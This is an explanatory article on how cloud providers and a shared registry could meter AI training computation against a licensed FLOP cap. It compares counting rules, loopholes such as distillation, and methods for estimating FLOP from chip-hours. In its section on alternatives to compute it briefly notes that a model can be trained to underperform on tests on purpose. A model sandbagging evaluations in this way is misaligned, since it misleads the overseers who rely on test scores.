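# Metering computing power against a licensed cap across several cloud providers

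## What would it mean to charge computation to a licence?

A metered computation licence would let an AI developer use up to a fixed amount of computation to train a model. Cloud providers would deduct computation from that amount as the developer used it. No such licence exists, but researchers have proposed many of its parts, and governments have written rules that rely on some of them.

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data. For a leading model, this occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that this gives governments a practical way to monitor AI development. More computation typically means a more capable model, and cloud companies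 bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total without reading its code or data. They can also cut off rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. Computation is an imperfect measure because the same amount yields a better model as training methods improve, so Egan and Heim wanted governments to review any fixed threshold regularly.

### The units and the account

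Computing work is measured in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is the figure given on a chip's data sheet. A licence would limit the total number of operations, not the speed.

The chips in question are *accelerators*, such as GPUs and TPUs. An accelerator's *peak rate* is the highest FLOP/s its maker says it can reach in a given number format. Real workloads run well below the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that a workload achieves over a period. A customer who holds one chip for one hour uses one *accelerator-hour*, whether the chip is busy or idle.

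A licence would have to state whether it counts *model operations* or *hardware operations*, because the two totals can differ for the same training run. Model operations are the arithmetic that the training algorithm requires, with no repeated work. Hardware operations are all the arithmetic that the chips execute, including calculations they repeat because storing the results would take too much memory.

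The *cap* is the total computation that the licence permits. The *drawdown* is the amount charged so far, and the *balance* is what remains. A *registry*, a record shared by all the suppliers, would hold these figures for every licence. When several suppliers serve one licence at once, each might see the same balance and use it, so that together they exceed the cap. A *reservation* prevents this by setting aside part of the balance for one supplier before the computation runs and settling the actual amount afterwards, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a guest's card.

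A *provider* is any company that supplies computing power, whether to outside customers or to its own AI developers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) deliberately include companies that supply their own developers, because a technology company could otherwise escape the rules by not classing itself as a customer.

### A cap of 10^26 FLOP at three providers

Suppose a developer holds a licence for 10^26 FLOP. It trains its model at three providers, A and B in one country and C in another. Each provider supplies 20,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the training run achieves 40% of that peak throughout.

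| | One provider | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Accelerator-hours a day | 480,000 | 1.44 million |
| FLOP/s at 40% utilisation | 7.9 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| FLOP a day | 6.8 × 10^23 | 2.05 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 146 days | 49 days |

The steady 40% is a simplification. Chips fail, runs pause, and utilisation varies from week to week, so a real balance would fall unevenly.

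### Following one day's charge

On the first day, provider A's chips do their 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips contain performance counters that can record data such as the number of instructions executed, although reading them may require a tool from the chip's maker. Provider A's billing system logs which servers the developer held and for how long. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect this billing data, along with data on power use and network traffic, and that customers would find the billing data very hard or impossible to falsify. Some providers also record the utilisation of each chip.

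Provider A uses these records to estimate the amount of computation, essentially by multiplying the chips' peak rate by their utilisation and the time in use. It sends the registry the licence number, the period and the amount. The registry adds the charge to the drawdown, and the balance falls to about 9.93 × 10^25 FLOP. After B and C report for the same day, the balance is about 9.79 × 10^25 FLOP. The licensing authority reads that figure and, if it has doubts, asks provider A for its supporting records.

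The developer knows the most of anyone in this chain. It knows the model, the code, the data and every provider it uses. Provider A knows who pays, which chips the customer has and for how many hours. By design, it typically cannot keep or inspect the code, the data or the training settings, and it cannot see what happens at B and C. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this last gap as the main limitation of provider records. The registry would close the gap by holding all three providers' totals, but it could not observe the chips, so if provider A understated its figure, the understated figure would go into the balance. The authority would have the licence terms, whatever the developer declared in its application, and the legal power to demand more.

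Two kinds of checking combine what these parties know. *Compute accounting* means estimating how much computation a customer or a site used, and checking that the declared uses explain it. Heim and colleagues introduced the term for the estimating alone. *Workload classification* means inferring from technical data whether chips were training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. Accounting is useful even without classification, because a customer's total is an upper limit on any single job within it, but that limit may be too high to count against a licence. If the developer also runs a public chatbot on provider A's chips, and the licence covers only training, the total overstates the licensed computation until somebody separates the chatbot's share from it.

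### Why a cap needs more counting than a threshold

Most existing rules on training computation use a reporting threshold. A developer that crosses it takes on a duty, such as notifying a ministry. The developer only has to establish whether the run passed the threshold, and it can often do so from its own logs. A 3% error in the count matters only for runs that finish close to the threshold. There is also no allowance to use up, so a developer that has reported at 10^26 FLOP may carry on to 10^27.

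Under a cap, someone has to track the remaining balance while the chips are running, because the work has to stop when it reaches zero. The later the usage reports arrive, the further the work can run past the cap. In the example, a one-hour delay lets the three providers exceed the cap by about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of the cap. A 30-day delay lets them exceed it by about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than 60%.

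The cap also depends on a total that no single provider has. When the balance reaches zero on day 49, each provider has supplied about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law had set only a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which each provider checked against its own records, none would have had anything to report. A developer might split its computation this way on purpose. Dividing one activity so that no single reporting party sees its full size is called *structuring*, a term from banking. Egan and Heim recount that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began to split them across accounts and days.

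Some thresholds also require continuous counting. Egan and Heim wanted providers to monitor use as it accumulates, so that a customer nearing the threshold goes through identity checks before crossing it. A provider that does this already keeps a running total for each large customer, which is much of what a cap would require of it. It would still need the other providers' totals and a rule for what happens when the licensed allowance runs out.

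### The nearest proposals

Heim and colleagues set out four roles for providers. As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they retain information on who used what. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and activities, and as *enforcers*, they restrict access for customers who break the rules. A metered licence would rely mostly on the last three. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is denying computing power to a developer that lacks a licence. That is a yes-or-no check, to which a metered licence would add a countdown of the computation left under the cap. Heim and colleagues offered their scheme as a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for use.

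*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes something closer to a meter, which it calls "compute provisioning audits". A cloud provider would use its allocation logs and billing records to calculate the FLOP each customer used, then check the sum against the accelerator-hours it billed. Twice a year it would send the totals to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. The audits would support a rule that does not exist either, under which BIS might let foreign cloud companies buy US chips if they sell no more than a set number of FLOP to customers outside the United States. Unlike a licence cap, which applies to the customer, this limit would apply to the cloud company.

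Reports twice a year would work poorly for a cap. The developer in the example uses up its licence in seven weeks, and the three providers could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in half a year, so the first report would come months after the breach had ended or grown very large. Avellar and Grunewald judged the audits' effectiveness to be medium, but did not test it. They also thought the audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information, because a customer could spread its work among several of them. The system of accredited auditors is still a proposal.

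Another proposal is to build the countdown into the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security circuits track a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Ansari says on-chip metering needs research and development. He reports an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. Even with such chips, somebody would have to divide one cap among 60,000 of them and move unused allowance between them.

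### The law on reporting cloud computation

The figure of 10^26 comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and it directed that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models on that scale. Owners also had to report the location of any cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. The 60,000 chips in the example would have stayed under this speed threshold even in a single building, because their combined peak is 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

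The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives the developer extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The run in the example would pass this threshold on its fifth day. Ansari points out that the American and European thresholds both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

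US export law has changed faster. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, it did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, since nothing passes to the customer. The Bureau could still attach conditions to individual chip sales. For example, licence terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January require buyers of certain chips in China to screen out unauthorised remote users.

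The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sending advanced chips to such a data centre now requires a licence once those companies can access more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the capacity of data centres that share resources or workloads is counted together, and that chips already installed abroad can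 come under the rule if their use changes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau maintains that its rules had already barred such rentals since 2023.

The new threshold applies to computing capacity, and a customer's use is not deducted from it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12,000,000 units equal about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but the rule applies at the same capacity whether the customer rents for a week or a decade. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also ended a scheme for approved data centres. These data centres had to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year.

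G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has announced a private assurance framework that may produce another kind of usage record. The framework, part of a US-led partnership called Pax Silica, is meant to show what customers use computing power for. Avellar and Grunewald described it as still under development.

Congress has considered giving the Bureau explicit power over cloud access, which a US licence with a FLOP cap for foreign customers would probably need. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities the Bureau can license and penalise, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported, and the bill lapses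 if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Bureau had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, but WilmerHale reads the November rule as the Bureau claiming much of that authority without one.

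## Which computation should count against the cap?

Making a model involves more computation than one long training run. Developers also start runs they later abandon, generate data with other models, train helper models and test the result, all on the same kinds of chips. Whoever writes the licence has to decide which of this work counts against the cap.

Nobody has written rules for which computation counts against a cap, but three sets exist for reporting thresholds. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers what developers should count when they check a model against the AI Act's thresholds. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Measuring Training Compute* contains recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies.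 *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles, partly to stop developers from gaming the count. Three of them concern scope: count everything a project spends on the way to the final system, exclude openly available resources that already existed, and exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four would allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and computation, and keep the rules up to date.

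| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the final model | Count | Count | Count |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Leave out if they only taught people lessons | Leave out | Count |
| Work repeated to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Synthetic data | Count, unless the data is public | No rule | Count, unless the data was already openly available |
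| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it | No specific rule | Count |
| Training of reward models | Leave out | No rule | Count |
| Fine-tuning | Count | No specific rule | Count |
| Training of teacher models | Leave out | No rule | Count |
| Evaluation | Leave out if purely diagnostic | No rule | Leave out if done only to reduce risk |
| Safety training | Count, because it changes the model | No specific rule | Leave out if it adds no capability |

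*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a test for techniques that no list mentions. Under this test, developers should count computation if it directly updates the final model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

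### Finished and abandoned runs

Everyone counts *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training computation when the European Union drafted the AI Act, so including or excluding the rest hardly changed the total. The choice now matters more because developers have moved more work into other stages.

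Rule-makers disagree about whether abandoned runs should count. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them out because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. The European Commission exempts computation that helped only through what people learned from it, such as research that led to a more efficient training technique. Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches, which they compare to the insights a developer takes from earlier work in the field. Casper and colleagues object that these exclusions let developers leave large parts of a project uncounted.

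A developer checking a threshold can wait until it knows which run became the final model, but a registry enforcing a cap has to deduct computation while the run is going. If the licence exempts abandoned runs, the registry must deduct their computation first and restore it later. The developer could then declare a run a failure, recover the balance and keep what it had learned. Counting abandoned runs permanently removes that incentive, but failed experiments then use up part of the cap, which gives developers a reason to ask for a larger one.

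A simpler choice is whether to count only the operations the model requires or all those the hardware performs, including calculations repeated to save memory. The Forum and the Commission leave out the repeated calculations, which the Forum says do nothing for the model's capability. Casper and colleagues would count them, because they want to measure the work a developer actually did. Either method can work for a cap if every provider uses the same one.

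### Data written by other models

*Synthetic data* is training material that AI models generate. A developer may generate many samples and keep only the best. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 must count the computation for all 100. The amounts can be large. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for a model called phi-4 took computation equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

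Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the text of the AI Act lists generating it as part of training. They argue that a developer can use the same data for many models, and that an auditor would struggle to tell from a dataset which model wrote it or how many samples the developer threw away. The auditing problem is smaller under a metered licence, because if the developer generates the data on chips at provider A, the registry can count the computation against the cap as it happens, and nobody has to reconstruct it from the dataset.

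That does not help when the developer buys text from another company's model, because the chips are on someone else's account. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the context and the market price of computation.

The Commission's exemption for public data also creates a loophole, because a developer could generate a dataset, publish it and then ask for the computation used to be deducted from its total. Casper and colleagues suggest a remedy for a similar trick, in which a developer openly releases a half-finished model so that it no longer counts. Regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released within, for example, six months before the project began.

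### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that score well. Most of the computation may go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates to the model would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the game positions were useful as training data mainly for the program that produced them.

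Their second case study, on a very different scale, is the language model Tülu 405B. Its developers trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one in each. Other models had written many of the answers and graded them. Erben and colleagues would count only the calculations that Tülu and its own earlier version performed on the pairs, which they estimate at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Tülu's average score on a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after the training on pairs.

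Small amounts of computation do not need a separate line in the account, but it is difficult to decide what counts as small. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of a model's training computation. On a licence for 10^26 FLOP, that could leave 2 × 10^25 FLOP without detailed records, twice the European threshold for an entire model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which on the same licence would still be up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

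*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, selected body of examples. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training, so counting it would use little of a developer's cap. A licence would also have to cover fine-tuning by other companies. In Europe, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original model had used the whole 10^26 FLOP, another company could add 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those obligations.

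### Testing and safety work

The European Commission does not count computation used for evaluation or *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Casper and colleagues also exempt some training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the accounting rules do not discourage safety work. Developers might label ordinary improvements as safety measures, so they would have to justify each exemption in a form that auditors could check.

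Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that adds capability, and because safety techniques can make a model more capable.

If tests counted against the cap, they would leave the developer less computation for training, which would be a reason to run fewer of them. Exempting tests seems sensible, since a test by itself doesn't change the model. The case for exempting safety training is weaker. If safety training takes about as much computation as the fine-tuning of Llama 3, counting it would use about 0.35% of the cap and avoid disputes about what the training was for.

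### The distillation loophole

In *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. If a licence counts only the student's training, the developer can use most of its computation to train the teacher, then transfer much of the teacher's ability to the student with little further computation. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. DistilBERT was a small model, and a modern student may need a larger share of its teacher's training computation.

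Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. They say DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the $6 million excluded the computation used to train R1.

The amount of computation missed by leaving out the teacher depends on whether it shares a pre-trained model with the student. If it does, a full count should include that model's pre-training once and add only the teacher's extra training. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model, took one fifth as much computation as pre-training its base model. A teacher that the developer pre-trained separately could add more computation than the student's entire training.

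Casper and colleagues credited the European Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final text lists the training of these models among the computation that developers need not include. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission's position changed on a number of points. Developers must still count the computation a teacher uses to generate private training data for the student, but they can ignore the much larger amount that may have been used to train the teacher.

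A metered licence could close most of the loophole by deducting the teacher model's training from the cap when it happens. It should deduct that training only once, even if the teacher later trains several students. A threshold rule can count the same teacher towards every student's total without harm, but repeated deductions would use up part of the cap for computation that nobody performed.

A teacher model trained before the licence began is harder to deal with. The authority could require the developer to declare it and start with a smaller balance. If the teacher is another company's open model, Casper and colleagues would exempt it, because anyone can already use its capabilities.

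### One project, three totals

Suppose the developer with the 10^26 FLOP licence runs the project below. The shares for synthetic data and reinforcement learning follow the figures for phi-4 and R1-Zero, and the other amounts are invented for illustration. The teacher model generates the synthetic data. The Forum's column counts reinforcement learning and both kinds of fine-tuning as training, and omits the items for which the brief has no rule. All amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the cap is 10.0.

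| | Used | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the final model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Work repeated to save memory | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Abandoned runs | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Training of the reward model | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
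| Fine-tuning for capability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training of the teacher | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning for safety | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11.1** | **6.0** | **5.0** | **10.8** |

The developer has 40% of its cap left under the Commission's rules and 50% under the Forum's, but it has already broken the licence under the rules of Casper and colleagues. The teacher model accounts for 3.0 of the 4.8 units by which Casper and colleagues' total exceeds the Commission's. If the Forum's members decided to count synthetic data, their total would match the Commission's.

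A cap means little until the licence sets the rules for counting computation. An authority that adopted the broadest rules would probably need to set a higher cap to permit the same model.

### What the provider can tell from its chips

Provider A could not produce any of the last three columns from its own records. It knows how many chips the developer had and how heavily the developer used them. According to Erben and colleagues, an advantage of hardware records is that they capture computation whatever the training technique, provided that the developer controls the chips. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell from these records what the computation was for.

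Training a teacher model and training a student model can look the same in provider A's records. The provider does not know whether the developer will abandon a run next week or publish a dataset next month. It also cannot tell whether a round of fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better code.

The developer would have to supply the remaining information. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that lists each activity, its purpose, how the amount was calculated and any evidence for an exemption. In the example, the three providers would report a total of 11.1 units, and the developer would have to explain every deduction from that figure. The authority could then audit the largest claims.

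### Charging everything or only declared training

The licensing authority could avoid these disputes by counting all of the developer's computation against the cap. Providers could apply that rule with the records they already keep, and a developer would gain nothing by relabelling its work.

But the total would also include computation used by any chatbot that the developer runs for the public. If the chatbot took a third of the computation in the example, the developer would still reach the cap on day 49, having used only 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for training. If the authority raised the cap to make room for the chatbot, the developer could shut the chatbot down, or move it to a provider outside the scheme, and use the extra allowance to train a larger model.

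If only declared training counted against the cap, the developer would name its training jobs and the registry would deduct nothing else. But a developer that wanted to exceed the cap could leave a job undeclared, so enforcing the rule would depend on whether providers or inspectors can tell training from other uses.

A compromise would count all computation against the cap by default and let the developer claim exemptions. Erben and colleagues recommend such a default for the European threshold, although their test probably exempts more than a cap should. For a metered licence, a short list of exemptions would be easiest to run and would give the developer fewer ways to pass off training as exempt work. The list could perhaps cover only serving customers and testing finished models.

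### Is computation still worth capping?

All these rules assume that limiting computation limits what a model can do. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued that this link was weakening. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believed was GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, and estimated that using the same computation for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

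Part of that gain came from letting the model reason for longer when it answered, and a training licence would not count that computation. Access to tools such as web search and coding software can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

Epoch AI nevertheless saw reasons to keep measuring computation. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies. The most advanced capabilities will also probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on computation. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable criterion at present.

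Alternatives to computation would be difficult to meter against a cap. A test score is available only once there is a model to test, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. Money is easier to count, and Casper and colleagues want a cost threshold alongside a computation threshold. They note that when a developer buys answers from another company's model, the invoice shows the price even if the computation is unknown. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in using cost, because computation gets cheaper every year and nobody has settled whether to include salaries and experiments.

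This defence of computation works better for a threshold than for a cap. A threshold selects models for closer examination, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A cap on its own has no such backup, so a developer that gets more capability from each FLOP can stay within its licence and build a model that the authority never meant to permit.

Counting the most productive kinds of training more heavily against the cap might help, but Epoch AI says that researchers have a poor understanding of how much each kind contributes. The authority would have to test models as well as count computation, and revise the cap as methods improve. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing accounting standards every three or six months. But a new rule on teacher models or synthetic data could immediately use up what remained of a developer's cap halfway through a training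 run, so each licence would probably have to keep the counting rules it started with.

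## How are usage records turned into an amount of computation?

Cloud companies bill for chips and time, so their invoices don't include a FLOP count. Provider A would have to calculate it from records it keeps for other reasons. The developer could make its own calculation from the model's design. Both calculations are short multiplications, and on a well-documented run they agree to within about a sixth. Either can also be off by a factor of two or more, usually because someone guessed how busy the chips were or copied the wrong speed from a data sheet.

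### What the provider has on file

Heim and colleagues went through the measurements available to a provider, from the bill down to readings taken inside the chip.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation log | Which chips the customer held, and when | Whether the chips did any work |
| Billed hours | Total accelerator-hours | Whether the customer used the hours it paid for |
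| Chip counters | Instructions executed and how busy the cores were | What the instructions were for |
| Memory traffic | How fast the chips read and wrote data | The number of operations, except as an estimate |
| Power | Whether the chips were working or idle | How fast they were working |
| Network traffic | Which chips worked together | How much arithmetic they did |

The bill is the easiest usage record to obtain. Providers charge for *on-demand* chips in increments as short as a second, so the charges stop soon after the customer gives the chips back. They also sell *reserved* chips for days or months at a time. The customer pays for a reserved chip whether or not it is used, so that part of the bill is a poor measure of use.

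Power readings can fill some of the gap because a chip draws much more power when it is working. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta reported that while it was training its Llama 3 models, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts in an instant when tens of thousands of chips paused or restarted together. A provider could see pauses like that on a power meter, but could not get the number of FLOP directly from the readings because power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues think that calibrating each type of chip might improve the estimate.

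Network records help show which chips belonged to the same job. Two chips that exchange a lot of data are probably working together, and traffic in and out of the data centre can show whether chips elsewhere took part.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. A licensing authority would need to see those procedures at all three providers before adding their totals.

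### From chip-hours to FLOP

The provider multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds in use × peak rate × utilisation

The European Commission calls this formula the *hardware-based approach* in the annex to its guidelines. For provider A's first day, the result is 20,000 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to calculate each period separately and add the results. That would suit a registry, since every charge already covers one period.

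The first two numbers come from the allocation log and the third from the chip's data sheet. Heim and colleagues describe two kinds of estimate for utilisation. In a *theoretical* estimate, the provider assumes a typical utilisation for all the chips it allocated, which shows what the customer could have done with them. In an *empirical* estimate, the provider measures how busy the processing cores were and applies those readings to the peak rate. Heim and colleagues expect that empirical estimates can be very precise.

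The word "utilisation" can also cause confusion. Common monitoring tools for Nvidia chips display a figure called "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. This figure can be close to 100% on a chip that is doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. A provider that put it into the formula would then record about two and a half times the actual amount of computation.

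### Counting from the model's design

A developer can also work out the arithmetic before it switches on a single chip. The European Commission calls this the *architecture-based approach*. Training text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token there is a *forward pass*, in which the model makes a prediction, and a *backward pass*, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. So for the whole run:

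Model operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission offers this formula as an approximation for some large *dense* language models, which use all their parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. The formula leaves out most of the computation for *attention*, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the omission matters more for models trained on very long documents.

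Provider A could not make this calculation because it does not know the number of parameters or tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets. This is one reason Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based approach for regulation. But chip records do not show what the computation was for, so a developer claiming an exemption would need to either support the claim with the architecture-based count or run the exempt work on separate chips. Erben and colleagues warn that using separate chips may slow communication between the two sets.

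Agreement between the two methods can also be misleading. Developers usually report *model FLOP utilisation*, which is the number of model operations divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time at their peak rate. NVIDIA gives this formula in its instructions for benchmarking Llama. If provider A multiplies the developer's percentage by the chips' time and peak rate, the time and peak rate cancel out, leaving the developer's own count of model operations. This doesn't check the developer's count, so provider A has to measure utilisation itself to get an independent figure.

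### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Few developers publish enough information to try both calculations, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips.

| Method | Result (10^25 FLOP) |
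|---|---|
| Chip-hours at 30% utilisation | 3.3 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues, including long texts | 4.06 |
| NVIDIA's figure for one 8,192-token sample, scaled up to all the tokens | 4.1 |

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. The three counts based on the model's design differ by less than 10%, and most of that difference comes from how they treat attention.

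If the chips had run at peak speed for all 30.84 million hours, they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that counted usage without allowing for utilisation would therefore have recorded a breach of a 10^26 FLOP cap, although the run used about 40% of it. The simple count of model operations implies an average utilisation of about 35%, and the detailed count implies 37%.

The chips went faster than that while training was under way. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38% to 43% of the peak, from a talk by Pavan Balaji on Meta's training. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP would take 28.2 million chip-hours, about 2.6 million fewer than Meta reported. The model card gives only a total for each model, so the extra hours could be time lost to failures, later stages of training or something else. A provider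 that measured this speed during training and applied it to every billed hour would have overcounted the computation by about 9%.

Other models have shown larger gaps. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models. An earlier survey that they cite had to guess some of the inputs and found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that falls closer to the lower one. For Llama at 40% utilisation, this gives about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

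### A 30% margin under a cap

The European Commission lets developers use any method if the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate computation before training finishes. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

An error of 30% is often acceptable for a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so none of the results in the table would have changed its legal position. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, however, a reported total of 10^26 could mean that the true total was anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. To be sure that the developer stayed within the cap, the authority would have to stop the work when the reported total reached 7.7 × 10^25, which would be about 11 days early in the example.

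Random errors mostly cancel out in a running account, which is an advantage over a single estimate. Meta found that Llama's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips, but over a few weeks this variation makes no difference to a measured total. The three providers in the example would make 147 daily charges between them. Even if each charge were wrong by about 30% in a random direction, the total would typically be wrong by about 2.5%.

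Most of the common errors go in the same direction every day, so they add up instead of cancelling out. A provider that starts with the wrong peak rate, for example, will probably keep using it. Each charge should therefore list the chip model, number format, hours and utilisation, and state whether the utilisation was measured or assumed. An auditor could then correct all the charges at once if one of these inputs turned out to be wrong.

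### Guessing how busy the chips were

The assumed utilisation is potentially the largest ordinary source of error. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation is usually 20% to 60% when training language models. Over that range, Llama's chip-hours would convert to between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

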